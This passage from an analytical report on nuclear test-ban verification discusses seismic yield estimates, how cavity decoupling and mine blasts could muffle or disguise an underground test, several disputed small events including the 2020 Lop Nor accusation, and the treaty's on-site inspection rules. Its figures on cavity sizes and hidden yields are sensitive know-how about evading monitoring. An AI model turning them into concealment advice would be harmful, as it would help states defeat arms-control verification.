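Takasaki had recorded xenon-133 above 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre six times in 2015, when there was no test. The CTBTO called the 2016 measurements inconclusive. In a conference abstract, CTBTO scientist Martin Kalinowski (2019) noted that the organisation had promptly linked xenon to only the first and third of the six tests, though later studies suggested that other samples might also contain traces.

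### How large was the 2017 test?

North Korea described its sixth test as a hydrogen bomb. The test's seismic signal was far stronger than those of the previous five, but estimates of the yield differed widely. The CTBTO first estimated the magnitude at 5.8 and later raised the estimate to 6.1. The US Geological Survey estimated 6.3, according to *Preface to the Focus Section on North Korea's September 2017 Nuclear Test*.

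With A = 4.45, the National Research Council's formula gives very different yields for these three magnitudes:

| Magnitude | Yield |
|---|---|
| 5.8 | 63 kt |
| 6.1 | 160 kt |
| 6.3 | 290 kt |

The choice of A matters even more. With Nevada's value, a magnitude of 6.1 corresponds to about 540 kilotons. The CTBTO's range of 100 to 600 kilotons is therefore about as wide as expected without better knowledge of the site.

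The depth of the device adds to the uncertainty. *Investigations of the 2017 North Korean Nuclear Test* (2019) put the depth at 0.6 kilometres and found that the shape of the mountain above strongly affected the seismic waves.

Comparison with an earlier test avoids some of these problems. Two explosions a few kilometres apart send waves along almost the same path to a distant station, so the rock along the way affects both about equally. The University of Vienna's *Nuclear test of the People's Republic of Korea* (2017) compared records from stations about 8,000 kilometres away in Austria and Slovakia. The September 2016 waves, enlarged 9.0 times, closely matched those of September 2017. *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* used seismic moment instead, and its figures for the two tests differ by a factor of 8.9.

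Even with such a precise ratio, the yield estimate depends on how deep the devices were buried. If both were at the same depth, the second was about nine times as powerful. If the second was deeper, which is the assumption behind the formula's slope of 0.75, the factor is about 19. If the September 2016 test yielded 7.4 kilotons, the 2017 test yielded between about 70 and 140 kilotons. The 7.4-kiloton figure is itself an estimate, since no outside scientist knows the true yield of any North Korean test.

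The same comparison works better for location. If the second explosion is 800 metres closer to a station than the first, its waves, travelling at 8 kilometres a second, take about a tenth of a second less to get there. Errors in the assumed wave speed affect both travel times almost equally, so they largely cancel out. Researchers used this method to show that the 2006 and 2009 tests were within about 2.5 kilometres of each other, even though the CTBTO could place the 2006 test only within an area of 880 square kilometres. For the 2017 test, the CTBTO narrowed the location to an area of 109 square kilometres.

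### The collapse and the later tremors

Eight and a half minutes after the 2017 explosion, the IMS recorded a second event. CTBTO analysts located it using cross-correlation, which measures how closely two wave patterns match as one shifts along the other. It came from approximately the same place as the explosion. Its magnitude was about 4.1, which was 2.0 units smaller than the explosion and about the same as the 2006 test. The analysts concluded that it was not an explosion, and by April 2018 the evidence pointed to the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion.

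In *Satellite radar observation of large surface collapses*, Baek, Jung and Kim (2020) measured horizontal surface shifts of up to about 5 metres, which they attributed mainly to the explosion and landslides.

More than 30 smaller tremors followed over the next seven months. The US Geological Survey measured one on 23 September at magnitude 3.5 but could not say whether it was natural, according to Fortune's *Earthquake Detected Near North Korea's Nuclear Test Site* (2017). The Survey could not determine the depth well, so it assumed 5 kilometres. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, thought the tremor was unlikely to be man-made and resembled the earlier collapse.

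### What six open tests say about a hidden one

Some commentators have drawn broad conclusions from these successes. NORSAR's *New nuclear test by North Korea* (2016) stated that the network ensures no test can go undetected. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* predicted that the system would also catch tests "less brazen" than North Korea's.

The six tests are weak evidence of how the network performs near its detection threshold, because all of them were well above it. The National Research Council put that threshold at magnitude 3.4 for Asia in 2007. The smallest test, in 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1 and produced waves five times as large as those of a 3.4 event. Twenty-two stations recorded it, when three would have been enough.

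The location was also favourable. Several IMS seismic stations lie within 1,200 kilometres of North Korea, and China, Japan and South Korea run dense earthquake networks of their own. Strong earthquakes are rare in North Korea, and mine blasts there are usually smaller than magnitude 3.5. After 2006, seismologists could also compare each new test with records of a known explosion at the same site.

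North Korea made no known attempt to muffle its explosions, and it announced each of them. In 2006 it announced its intention to test six days in advance. The seismic detections did not depend on these announcements, since in 2009 and 2013 governments had the first data before North Korea announced the tests. The announcements mattered more for establishing that the explosions were nuclear, because the IMS found no conclusive xenon evidence after four of the six tests.

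The National Research Council had good reason to call North Korea's first test (2006) an excellent real-world trial of seismic methods for an explosion below one kiloton in a new region. Seismologists had no earlier explosion at Punggye-ri to guide them and did not know the depth of the device. They still identified the explosion using P/S ratios, a method they had developed with explosions elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the method can work at a new site, at least where there are good stations nearby and enough earthquakes for comparison.

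However, the North Korean tests only tested the network's ability to identify explosions that were not concealed. If North Korea had reduced the 2006 explosion's seismic waves to a fifth of their size, the signal would have been at the network's detection threshold.

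## How an underground test could be hidden, and how large it could be

The simplest way to hide an underground test is to make it small. When archives of seismic recordings from Central Asia opened after the Soviet collapse, seismologists found 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site that they had missed when relying on distant stations. Most were below a kiloton, according to the National Academy of Sciences. A state that wants to test something larger has to weaken the signal or disguise it. The expert panels of 2002 and 2012 both concluded that only two methods deserve serious attention: decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity, and hiding the test among mine blasts.

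### How a cavity muffles an explosion

A fully coupled explosion melts and crushes the rock around it and pushes it outward to form a cavity. This permanent deformation produces strong seismic waves. If the device is instead detonated in the middle of a large existing cavity, most of the energy heats and compresses the gas inside. The gas then presses on the walls far less violently than a shock wave in solid rock would.

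Rock under moderate pressure springs back when the pressure drops. Beyond its elastic limit it cracks, crushes or flows, and does not return to its old shape. An explosion is "fully decoupled" if the cavity is large enough to keep the surrounding rock within this limit. Such an explosion still sends out seismic waves, because the cavity walls move.

Once the cavity has reached that size, enlarging it further does not weaken the signal. The gas pressure P is proportional to the yield Y divided by the cavity's volume V, while the strength of the low-frequency waves is proportional to the pressure times the volume:

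signal ∝ P × V ∝ (Y / V) × V = Y

Doubling the cavity's volume halves the pressure, but the pressure acts on a cavity twice as large, so the two changes cancel and the signal depends only on the yield.

The decoupling factor is an explosion's actual yield divided by its apparent yield. Fully decoupling a one-kiloton explosion in salt requires a spherical cavity with a radius of about 25 metres and a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. The gas pressure in the cavity would still reach 100 to 150 times atmospheric pressure. At a given depth, the required volume is proportional to the yield, so the radius is proportional to the cube root of the yield.

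### The tests in salt

The United States presented the idea of decoupling at test-ban talks with the Soviet Union and Britain in 1959. American scientists first tested it with a nuclear explosion in 1966, in a salt dome (a large, bulb-shaped body of salt) in Mississippi. They set off a device called Sterling inside the cavity left by Salmon, a much larger, fully coupled explosion. They then compared the seismic waves from the two explosions to work out how much the cavity had weakened the signal. The Soviet Union carried out a similar but larger experiment at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, in 1976.

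| | Sterling, 1966 | Azgir, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion that made the cavity | 5.3 kt (Salmon) | 64 kt |
| Average cavity radius | 16.7 m | 37 m |
| Yield of the test in the cavity | 0.38 kt | 8 to 10 kt |
| Decoupling factor | About 72 | 12 to 15 |
| Apparent yield | About 5 tons | About 530 to 830 tons |

The factor of 70 that people still use in arguments about hidden tests, as senators did in 1999, comes from the Sterling test. Calculations before the test had predicted a factor of about 125. The National Research Council cites a later study of the data, which concluded that Sterling was almost fully decoupled and that a larger cavity would not have increased the factor much beyond 70.

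The Azgir cavity was large enough to fully decouple only about 3 kilotons. With a decoupling factor of 70, a 3-kiloton explosion there would have looked like one of about 43 tons. The actual explosion was about three times as powerful as that hypothetical one, but its apparent yield was 12 to 19 times as large. The decoupling factor therefore falls steeply when the yield is too large for the cavity. Computer models that matched the Sterling result predicted a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times the observed value.

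Sources disagree about whether the Soviet experiment escaped notice. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that the cavity hid the explosion from stations outside the Soviet Union. The National Research Council gives the explosion a magnitude of 4.06 and reports that many stations in Europe and Asia, and stations as far away as Canada, recorded it. News reports at the time identified it as a decoupled nuclear test. Kitov offers no measurements to support the claim that it was hidden, so the Council's account is more convincing.

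These are the only two nuclear explosions with a well-measured decoupling factor, and both were in salt. Mill Yard, a 1985 American test in soft rock in Nevada, may also have produced a weakened signal, but experts disagree about how much weaker. In hard rock, scientists have tried only chemical explosions, up to about 10 tons. NORSAR's *Analysis of cavity-decoupled chemical explosions* (2002) describes one such series in Sweden. The National Research Council put the factor for hard rock at 20 to 40, well below that for salt.

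The difference matters because the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites have no salt deposits thick enough for a decoupled test, and North Korea has no known salt deposits. The American government never made further nuclear decoupling experiments a priority, except at very small yields, although opponents of a test ban had cited decoupling as a main objection for decades.

### Why the factor shrinks at high frequencies

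The factor of 70 applies to low-frequency waves. The waves from an explosion are about equally strong at all frequencies up to a "corner frequency" and weaken quickly above it. A fully coupled explosion disturbs a large volume of rock, which gives it a low corner frequency. A decoupled explosion of the same yield acts like a much smaller source, so its corner frequency is higher.

In one set of calculations for a 10-kiloton explosion, the corner frequency is about 2 cycles per second (Hz) for the coupled signal and about 12.5 Hz for the decoupled one. Between these frequencies, only the coupled signal weakens as frequency rises, so the decoupling factor falls from 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 Hz. For one kiloton, it falls to about 30 at 15 Hz and 10 at 25 Hz.

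Distant stations record mainly low frequencies, which decoupling weakens most. Regional stations can often record frequencies up to 20 Hz where such waves travel well, including in most of Russia and all of North Korea, so decoupling has less effect on the signals they record. Estimates of its effect at different frequencies come from models, however, and no one has measured it for a nuclear explosion of a kiloton or more in hard rock.

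### From a detection threshold to a hidden yield

With a factor of 70, a one-kiloton explosion looks like one of 1,000 / 70 = 14 tons. In a region where waves travel well, the magnitude formula gives:

mb = 4.45 + log₁₀(0.014) = 2.6

In a region like Nevada, the magnitude would be 2.2. A similar calculation from the Azgir explosions gives 2.4 for one kiloton in the salt there. All three magnitudes are well below the treaty network's normal threshold, although 2.6 is above the threshold of 2.0 to 2.5 for Novaya Zemlya.

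The same arithmetic also works in reverse. The network's threshold of magnitude 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa corresponds to 0.09 kilotons fully coupled. Multiplying by 70 gives about 6 kilotons. The cavity for such a test would need a radius of:

25 × 6.2^(1/3) = 46 metres

It would be 92 metres across, with a volume of about 400,000 cubic metres, enough to hold the water of 160 Olympic swimming pools.

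The National Research Council did this calculation for several thresholds, all for a 90 percent chance of detection:

| Monitoring | Magnitude (mb) | Fully coupled | In salt (factor 70) | In hard rock (factor 20 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good regional networks | 2.8 | 0.02 kt | 1.6 kt | 0.4 to 0.9 kt |
| IMS in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America | 3.4 | 0.09 kt | 6.2 kt | 1.7 to 3.6 kt |
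| IMS elsewhere | 3.8 | 0.2 kt | 16 kt | 4 to 9 kt |

A tester would have only a 10 percent chance of escaping detection at these yields. To have a 90 percent chance, the tester would have to reduce the yield by a factor of about 2.5 to 4, for example from the 6.2 kilotons in the middle row to 2.5 kilotons.

The committee warned against treating these figures as practical limits. No one has achieved a factor of 70 even at one kiloton, and suitable salt domes exist in only a few parts of the world. The table is best read as what would be possible if everything except the seismic signal went perfectly.

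Some people have claimed that a state could hide a test of 20 or even 50 kilotons. Even if muffling made these explosions appear 70 times smaller, they would have magnitudes of about 3.9 and 4.3 where seismic waves travel well, far above the detection thresholds for Europe and Asia.

### Why the 2002 panel stopped at one or two kilotons

The National Academy of Sciences panel used a round detection threshold of 100 tons, which gives an upper limit of 7 kilotons for a hidden test. It rejected the 7-kiloton figure as implausible and concluded that a state could not reliably hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. Such a test could also be detected by means other than seismic waves.

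The first problem is digging the cavity, which takes years, heavy equipment and somewhere to put the excavated material, all of which satellites or informants might notice. Companies have made very large caverns in salt to store oil and gas, so the engineering is possible, but they had no need to keep the work secret. The 2012 committee noted that several very large caverns in deep salt had partly or completely collapsed.

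The Americans and Soviets made cavities with nuclear explosions, but a country trying to hide a test could not do this without being noticed. The explosion that makes a cavity must be about 14 to 20 times as large as the one the cavity can later fully decouple, and the network would easily detect it. Soviet explosions left eight cavities in salt that could fully decouple a kiloton or more, all at known sites in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan that others can watch. Earthquakes are also very rare in most areas with thick salt, so even a small seismic event there would attract attention.

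Decoupling does not reduce the amount of radioactive gas a test produces. A one-kiloton test produces about as much xenon in a large cavity as in solid rock, and the gas may escape more easily from the cavity. A fully coupled explosion can squeeze nearby cracks shut, but a decoupled one leaves existing cracks as they are while hot gas pushes at high pressure against some 8,000 square metres of wall. Cracks in salt can heal, but those in hard rock do not. Kitov agrees with the American panels on this point, and expects that gas leaking through hard rock could reveal a test that seismic stations had missed.

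The yield may also differ from the plan, especially for a new design, since the test is often meant to find out how well the design works. Azgir shows that an explosion three times too large for its cavity can produce a signal more than ten times larger than intended. A tester also could not measure in advance how well a cavity would work without setting off an explosion in it.

Finally, the tester would have to hide the signals from the IMS, foreign intelligence, and thousands of seismometers that belong to earthquake researchers. Everyone involved would have to keep the secret, possibly for many years.

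A project with a good chance of surviving each of these risks may still have a poor chance of surviving all of them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that construction, leaking gas, an unexpected yield, seismic waves and human disclosure each had a 15 percent chance of exposing the test, independently of one another. The chance of escaping all five would be:

0.85⁵ = 0.44

Three separate tests, each with the same five risks, would have only a 9 percent chance of all remaining secret.

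The real risks are not independent. A skilled and disciplined organisation would probably do better on all of them, so its overall chance of success would be higher than this multiplication suggests. A leak or an unusual construction site might also raise suspicion without proving anything. The panel's figure of 1 to 2 kilotons is a judgement about what a state could hide with confidence, not the result of a calculation of this kind. The panel acknowledged that experts had found it hard to agree on a maximum yield. A state that needed only one test and was willing to take more risk might attempt a larger one.

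The 2012 committee was somewhat more confident in the monitoring. Its one-kiloton limit for a hidden test, which allows a 10 percent risk of detection, applies to Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America. For the world as a whole, the committee considered evasion credible only below "a few kilotons", and only up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored places. The seismologists on its subcommittee thought a tester in hard rock would be wise not to exceed 500 tons.

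Other specialists, including William Leith and Lawrence Turnbull, proposed that large cavities could conceal tests well above one kiloton. The existing experiments cannot settle the disagreement, because no well-measured decoupled nuclear test falls between Sterling's 0.38 kilotons and Azgir's 8 to 10. The case for a low limit is strongest in hard rock, where a tester would have to trust models that failed to predict the results even in salt. It is weaker for an experienced nuclear power with access to a suitable salt dome far from good regional stations.

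### Hiding a test among mine blasts

A state might try to disguise a nuclear test as a mine blast, since large mines regularly set off hundreds of tons of chemical explosives and sometimes more than 10 kilotons. But mines almost always use "ripple firing", in which many small charges go off one after another over several seconds or longer. This breaks rock more effectively and typically makes the seismic signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion of the same total size. A nuclear device releases its energy all at once, so its signal tends to stand out.

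A 1993 study of combined seismic records concluded that an explosion hidden in a mine blast could be no larger than about 10 percent of the blast. The National Research Council used this rule to estimate a limit of 20 to 60 tons for a fully coupled test, but elsewhere in the same appendix it gives a limit of a few hundred tons. Which limit applies seems to depend on whether the 10 percent is measured against the single explosion that would produce the same seismic signal as the blast or against the mine's whole charge. To hide a one-kiloton test, a tester would also need a decoupling cavity and would face the difficulties that come with one.

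Few mines produce signals large enough to be useful as cover. In the IDC's bulletins for 2007 and 2008, the committee found six regions with regular mine blasts above magnitude 3.5. Frequent blasts also give seismologists many records to compare with a new event, and blasts at the surface produce infrasound that a deep, well-sealed explosion does not. The treaty encourages but does not require states to report chemical explosions of 300 tons or more. If a government insisted that a suspicious event was a single large chemical blast, other states might find the claim hard to check from a distance.

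In 1979 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear device with a yield of about 300 tons in a Ukrainian coal mine. The *New York Times* reported the explosion in 1992, and a year later two seismologists published its time and a magnitude of 3.3, based on old records from the NORSAR array. The signal was weaker than expected for a test in hard rock, probably because the rock at the mine was soft. The NORSAR records do not show that anyone outside the Soviet Union recognised the explosion as nuclear at the time.

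### Hiding a test in an earthquake

Another old idea is to prepare a test, wait for a large earthquake and set off the device while the ground is still shaking. In 2012 the National Research Council judged this unlikely to work. The wait could last years, and the tester would have only minutes to act. Seismic arrays can separate waves coming from different directions, and filters can often separate the high frequencies of a small nearby explosion from the lower frequencies of a large distant earthquake.

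Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) challenged part of this conclusion. They scaled down records of real explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones and added them to recordings from the NVAR array there. They then used a sensitive detector that searches for waves similar to those of a known explosion. It found a shallow 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time in ordinary background noise, but only 37 percent of the time when the signal overlapped with an earthquake's.

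The earthquakes in this comparison occurred within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 kilometres away, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). The same source reports a similar effect in swarms of small earthquakes, where the detection rate for repeating natural events fell from 92 to 16 percent. Such swarms could reduce detection rates even if no one planned to use them as cover.

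The study is most relevant to claims that special methods can monitor a test site down to a few tons. Its detection rates show that such thresholds need to account for nearby earthquakes as well as ordinary noise. The result does not mean that an earthquake could hide a kiloton test. By the magnitude formula for Nevada, a fully coupled nuclear explosion of 1.7 tons would have a magnitude of only about 1.3, far too small for the IMS to detect reliably even under quiet conditions. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025), masking can work only if the explosion is small enough for only one array to detect it and if no radioactive material leaks out.

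### Physics Experiment 1

The United States is now running experiments in Nevada that should provide much better data on decoupling. *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for Physics Experiment 1, which includes three underground chemical explosions in a tunnel under Aqueduct Mesa. All three use 13.58 tonnes of the same explosive in similar volcanic rock, but the space around the charge differs. Scientists can therefore attribute much of the difference between the signals to that space.

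| Explosion | Chamber | Date |
|---|---|---|
| PE1-A, fully coupled | Small, filled with sand | 18 October 2023 |
| PE1-B, fully decoupled | Half-sphere with a radius of 11 m | Planned for 2026 |
| PE1-DL, partly decoupled | Half-sphere with a radius of 3.8 m | Planned for 2027 |

The first explosion was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). That is slightly more than the 14 tons that a fully decoupled one-kiloton test would appear to be. Seismic stations recorded it at distances of at least 300 kilometres. Nearby instruments measured pressure, ground movement, sound, electromagnetic signals and the spread of tracer gases. This was the explosion that pushed gas past the tunnel's plug, as xenon researchers later reported.

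Arena (2025) reported in *Explosive evidence* that scientists were already using the results to check their computer models and detection methods. The data had also led them to revise some of their ideas about how electromagnetic waves and carbon monoxide travel through the rock at the site.

On 30 September 2026 the American government set off another chemical explosion in the same tunnel, with radioactive tracers. The National Nuclear Security Administration described it in *NNSA Conducts Nonproliferation Experiment to Strengthen America’s Nuclear Explosion Detection Capabilities* (2026) as an experiment to improve detection of decoupled explosions, the kind of test the United States accuses China of conducting in June 2020. The date and purpose match the plan for PE1-B, though the agency did not use that name. Sensors recorded ground motion, infrasound, electromagnetic signals, gases and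 weather conditions.

The agency did not announce a decoupling factor or any other measurements. Under the project's rules, the team has two years to study the data from each experiment before releasing them, so the full records may not become public until about September 2028.

Seismologists will then be able to compare the coupled and decoupled signals directly, at many distances and frequencies. They should also be able to measure how quickly the decoupling factor falls at the high frequencies that nearby stations record, which so far they know mainly from calculations. Applying the results to a kiloton nuclear test will still require a large extrapolation, because the charges are about 60 times smaller, the rock is volcanic tuff rather than salt or granite, and chemical explosives release their energy from a much larger volume than a nuclear device.

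## Disputed small events and the inspections the treaty cannot yet order

In 1997, 2010 and 2020, faint signals from near known nuclear test sites led to claims that a government had carried out a secret test. Specialists settled the first case within months but still disagree about the second. The third became a public dispute only in 2026, when most of the evidence that inspectors could have collected had long since decayed.

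### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya. American officials had been watching activity at the site and suspected a test, while Russia said the event was an earthquake. An explosion of that magnitude would have yielded about 160 tons, according to the National Research Council's formula for Novaya Zemlya.

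More accurate location estimates put the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. A smaller shock followed from the same area a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake, and the ratio of P waves to S waves was also consistent with an earthquake. In November a panel advising the CIA concluded that the event was not nuclear, though the episode came up again in the Senate debate of 1999.

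Seismologists could settle the case because they had good recordings of the event, whose waves were 10 to 30 times larger than the smallest the Nordic arrays can detect from Novaya Zemlya. The activity at the test site had made the signal look suspicious but turned out to be unrelated.

### North Korea, 2010

In May 2010, stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon and its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. One product, barium-140, forms from a type of xenon with a half-life of 14 seconds, so the gas must have separated from its source almost at once. In 2012, the Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer argued that North Korea had carried out a small nuclear test, whose yield he first estimated at 50 to 200 tons.

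No one had reported a matching seismic event. Seismologists at Columbia University searched the records of a station in north-eastern China for five days that fitted De Geer's proposals and found nothing. They concluded that any fully coupled explosion near the test site on those days could not have had a yield much larger than a ton.

In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported an event of about magnitude 1.5 on a different day, 12 May 2010, and interpreted it as a nuclear explosion of about 3 tons. A year later a group that included Paul Richards of Columbia compared the event's P and S waves and concluded that it looked much more like an earthquake. A later study, *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence for the 12 May 2010 low-yield nuclear test*, placed the event within 2 kilometres of North Korea's 2009 test, compared it with local earthquakes and explosions, and again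 classified it as a small explosion.

The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence, a sign that such a weak signal contains little information. Only the xenon could show that an explosion was nuclear, and the xenon data are hard to combine with the seismic data. A cavity would have had to weaken the signal of a 50 to 200 ton explosion by a factor of about 17 to 67 to make it look like a 3 ton explosion.

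### The accusation over Lop Nor

At 09:18 Universal Time on 22 June 2020, an IMS array at Makanchi, in eastern Kazakhstan, recorded two faint signals from the direction of Lop Nor. They attracted no public attention until 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on the day of the signals. He said that China had used decoupling to conceal its testing. A former senior official told CNN that the US government had declassified the information.

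DiNanno gave neither a time nor a magnitude. According to the CTBTO, Robert Floyd replied the same day that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that Floyd's statement fully demonstrated that the accusation was groundless, but the statement could not prove that no test had happened. Li also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

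On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, that the event had a magnitude of 2.75 and was almost certainly "a singular explosion" (Connecticut Public, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He ruled out mine blasts and called the data "entirely not consistent with an earthquake" (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). He would not estimate the yield or say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data.

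The CTBTO then confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave, but said it could not establish their cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned the events in its first statement.

The two statements are compatible, however, because the first responded to reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, before the United States had published a time, while the second addressed a particular minute. The two events also seem to have been too small to appear in the IDC's reviewed bulletin. Kitov found only one event in the bulletin for the surrounding region that day, a magnitude 3.87 event 80 minutes later and far to the north-west.

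### Where the signals came from

The CTBTO gave the approximate positions of the two events as 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E. These points are about 59 kilometres apart. Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site, although Yeaw had said the explosion took place at Lop Nor.

Both distances are uncertain because the estimates rest on weak signals at one station. At the distance Yeaw gave, 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction would move the estimated source sideways by 63 kilometres. A one-second error in the delay between the P and S waves would change its estimated distance from the station by about 12 kilometres. The two events may therefore have happened in the same place, and the test site remains a possible location, but the signals do not show that either event happened there.

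Earlier Chinese tests were much easier to locate. Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues (2004) used near and distant stations to precisely locate 19 underground tests conducted between 1976 and 1996 in *Lop Nor Revisited*. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) lists magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten tests documented from 1990 onward. Even the smallest of those produced waves about 140 times larger than those from a magnitude 2.75 event.

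### Explosion or earthquake?

NORSAR found a signal at the same time in its own analysis. Its press release, quoted by the Arms Control Association, described P waves that were strong compared with the S waves, which can indicate an explosion. But it added that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could not confirm or refute the American claim, and its head of seismology and verification, Ben Dando, told NPR that the event might have been natural.

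Other specialists were cautious. Jeffrey Lewis found no sign of an explosion near the test site in public seismic data for that day, according to Michigan Public (2026), though he searched before Yeaw released the time of the event. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the shaking. He saw nothing in the published information that proved the event was an explosion, was nuclear or took place at the Chinese test site.

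Seismologists can say much more about a larger event. In February 2022, an event of magnitude 4.8 near the test site produced waves about 110 times larger than the disputed ones. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, could compare these waves with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that they more closely resembled those of the earthquakes.

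Small events are also common in this part of China. Kitov searched IMS data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals similar to those of known events and found 30 possible events across a wide area, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed them. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, so he suspected that most came from mines and other industry. The disputed signals arrived within the same hours, when faint signals were not unusual in the region, though this does not show that they came from industry.

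SWP, a German foreign policy institute, made the most detailed later argument for a test in its August 2026 paper *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*. The paper attributes the second signal to the collapse of the cavity after the explosion. It also takes an American estimate of 10 tons for the apparent yield and multiplies it by 20 to 40, the expected decoupling factor in hard rock, to get 200 to 400 tons. SWP considers this too large for the experiments the treaty allows and therefore a strong sign of a nuclear explosion.

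This argument is partly circular, because the yield is that large only if China used a decoupling cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove. The collapse also fits poorly with full decoupling, which leaves the surrounding rock undamaged. A collapse within 12 seconds would suggest that the explosion had damaged the rock, in which case the cavity would probably have weakened the signal less. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive.

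Satellite images have not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared an image of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 with one from 25 June, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but noted that a test could have left no visible trace or taken place elsewhere on the site. According to TWZ, an American government report from June 2020 had raised concerns about excavation and explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur. Similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites, so it is weak evidence of a nuclear explosion on a particular day.

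### One magnitude, many possible yields

With the National Research Council's value of 4.45 for Lop Nor, the magnitude formula gives:

log₁₀(Y) = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.70, so Y = 0.02 kilotons

That is 20 tons for a fully coupled explosion. The table multiplies this figure by several decoupling factors.

| Possible source | Decoupling factor | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Small earthquake | None | None |
| Fully coupled explosion, chemical or nuclear | 1 | About 20 tons |
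| Explosion in a cavity that is too small | 10 | About 200 tons |
| Explosion in a large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | About 400 to 800 tons |
| Explosion in a large cavity in salt | 70 | About 1.4 kilotons |

The starting figure of 20 tons is also uncertain. Osugi reports a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes, while Dando spoke of perhaps tens of tons. An error of 0.3 magnitude units would double or halve every yield in the table, and a magnitude based on one station could easily be wrong by that much.

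The scenario in the last row is the least likely at Lop Nor. The National Research Council found no salt deposits there thick enough for a decoupled test, although Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. China's past underground tests were in granite and other rock. The other scenarios fit the published signal, so the seismic data cannot show whether the event was an earthquake, a blast that the treaty allows or a nuclear test of several hundred tons.

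### How an on-site inspection would work

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) that the negotiators never meant the monitoring network to work alone. The treaty also provides for confidence-building measures, consultation between governments, and on-site inspections. A government could ask another to explain a suspicious event and would be entitled to an answer within 48 hours. It could request an inspection if the answer did not satisfy it, or without asking first. None of these rights exists until the treaty enters into force.

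A request for an inspection would have to rely on IMS data, a state's national technical means, or both. The Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to approve. Because abstentions do not count as approval, 22 members could block an inspection without voting against it. Inspectors should reach the country within six days of the request.

Inspectors could search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The inspection could last 60 days and could be extended by another 70. The Council could stop it after receiving a progress report due by day 25, and a majority of the Council would have to approve any drilling.

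The inspected state could also restrict access to parts of the area, up to 4 square kilometres per site and 50 square kilometres in total, or 5 percent of the largest possible search area. If the state put a square restricted site around the place where it had tested, inspectors at the edge could still get within a kilometre of the explosion. The National Research Council judged this close enough to sample gas, use geophysical instruments and drill at an angle towards the cavity. Inspectors might also be able to infer where to look from the sites the state chose to restrict.

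Inspectors would first narrow the search area with flights and visual inspection. They would use portable seismometers to check for aftershocks, the small tremors that follow as damaged rock settles. Magnetic, electrical and gravity measurements could reveal a pipe or a hidden cavity. Finally, inspectors would look for radioactive material showing that the explosion was nuclear. They would need to know the location to within a few kilometres to take gas samples and to within about 100 metres to drill.

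One of the most useful gases is argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. Its half-life is 35 days, three times that of xenon-131m. In the committee's model of a one-kiloton test, inspectors would probably detect radioactive gas at the surface if they sampled within 150 days. After 150 days, 5 percent of the argon would remain, and almost none of the xenon.

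The committee expected an inspection to have a high chance of finding evidence of an explosion larger than about 100 tons, provided that monitoring had located the event well enough and the host did not obstruct the inspectors. Much below 100 tons, an inspection would probably find nothing unless the inspectors had other help, such as an informant.

### Practice inspections

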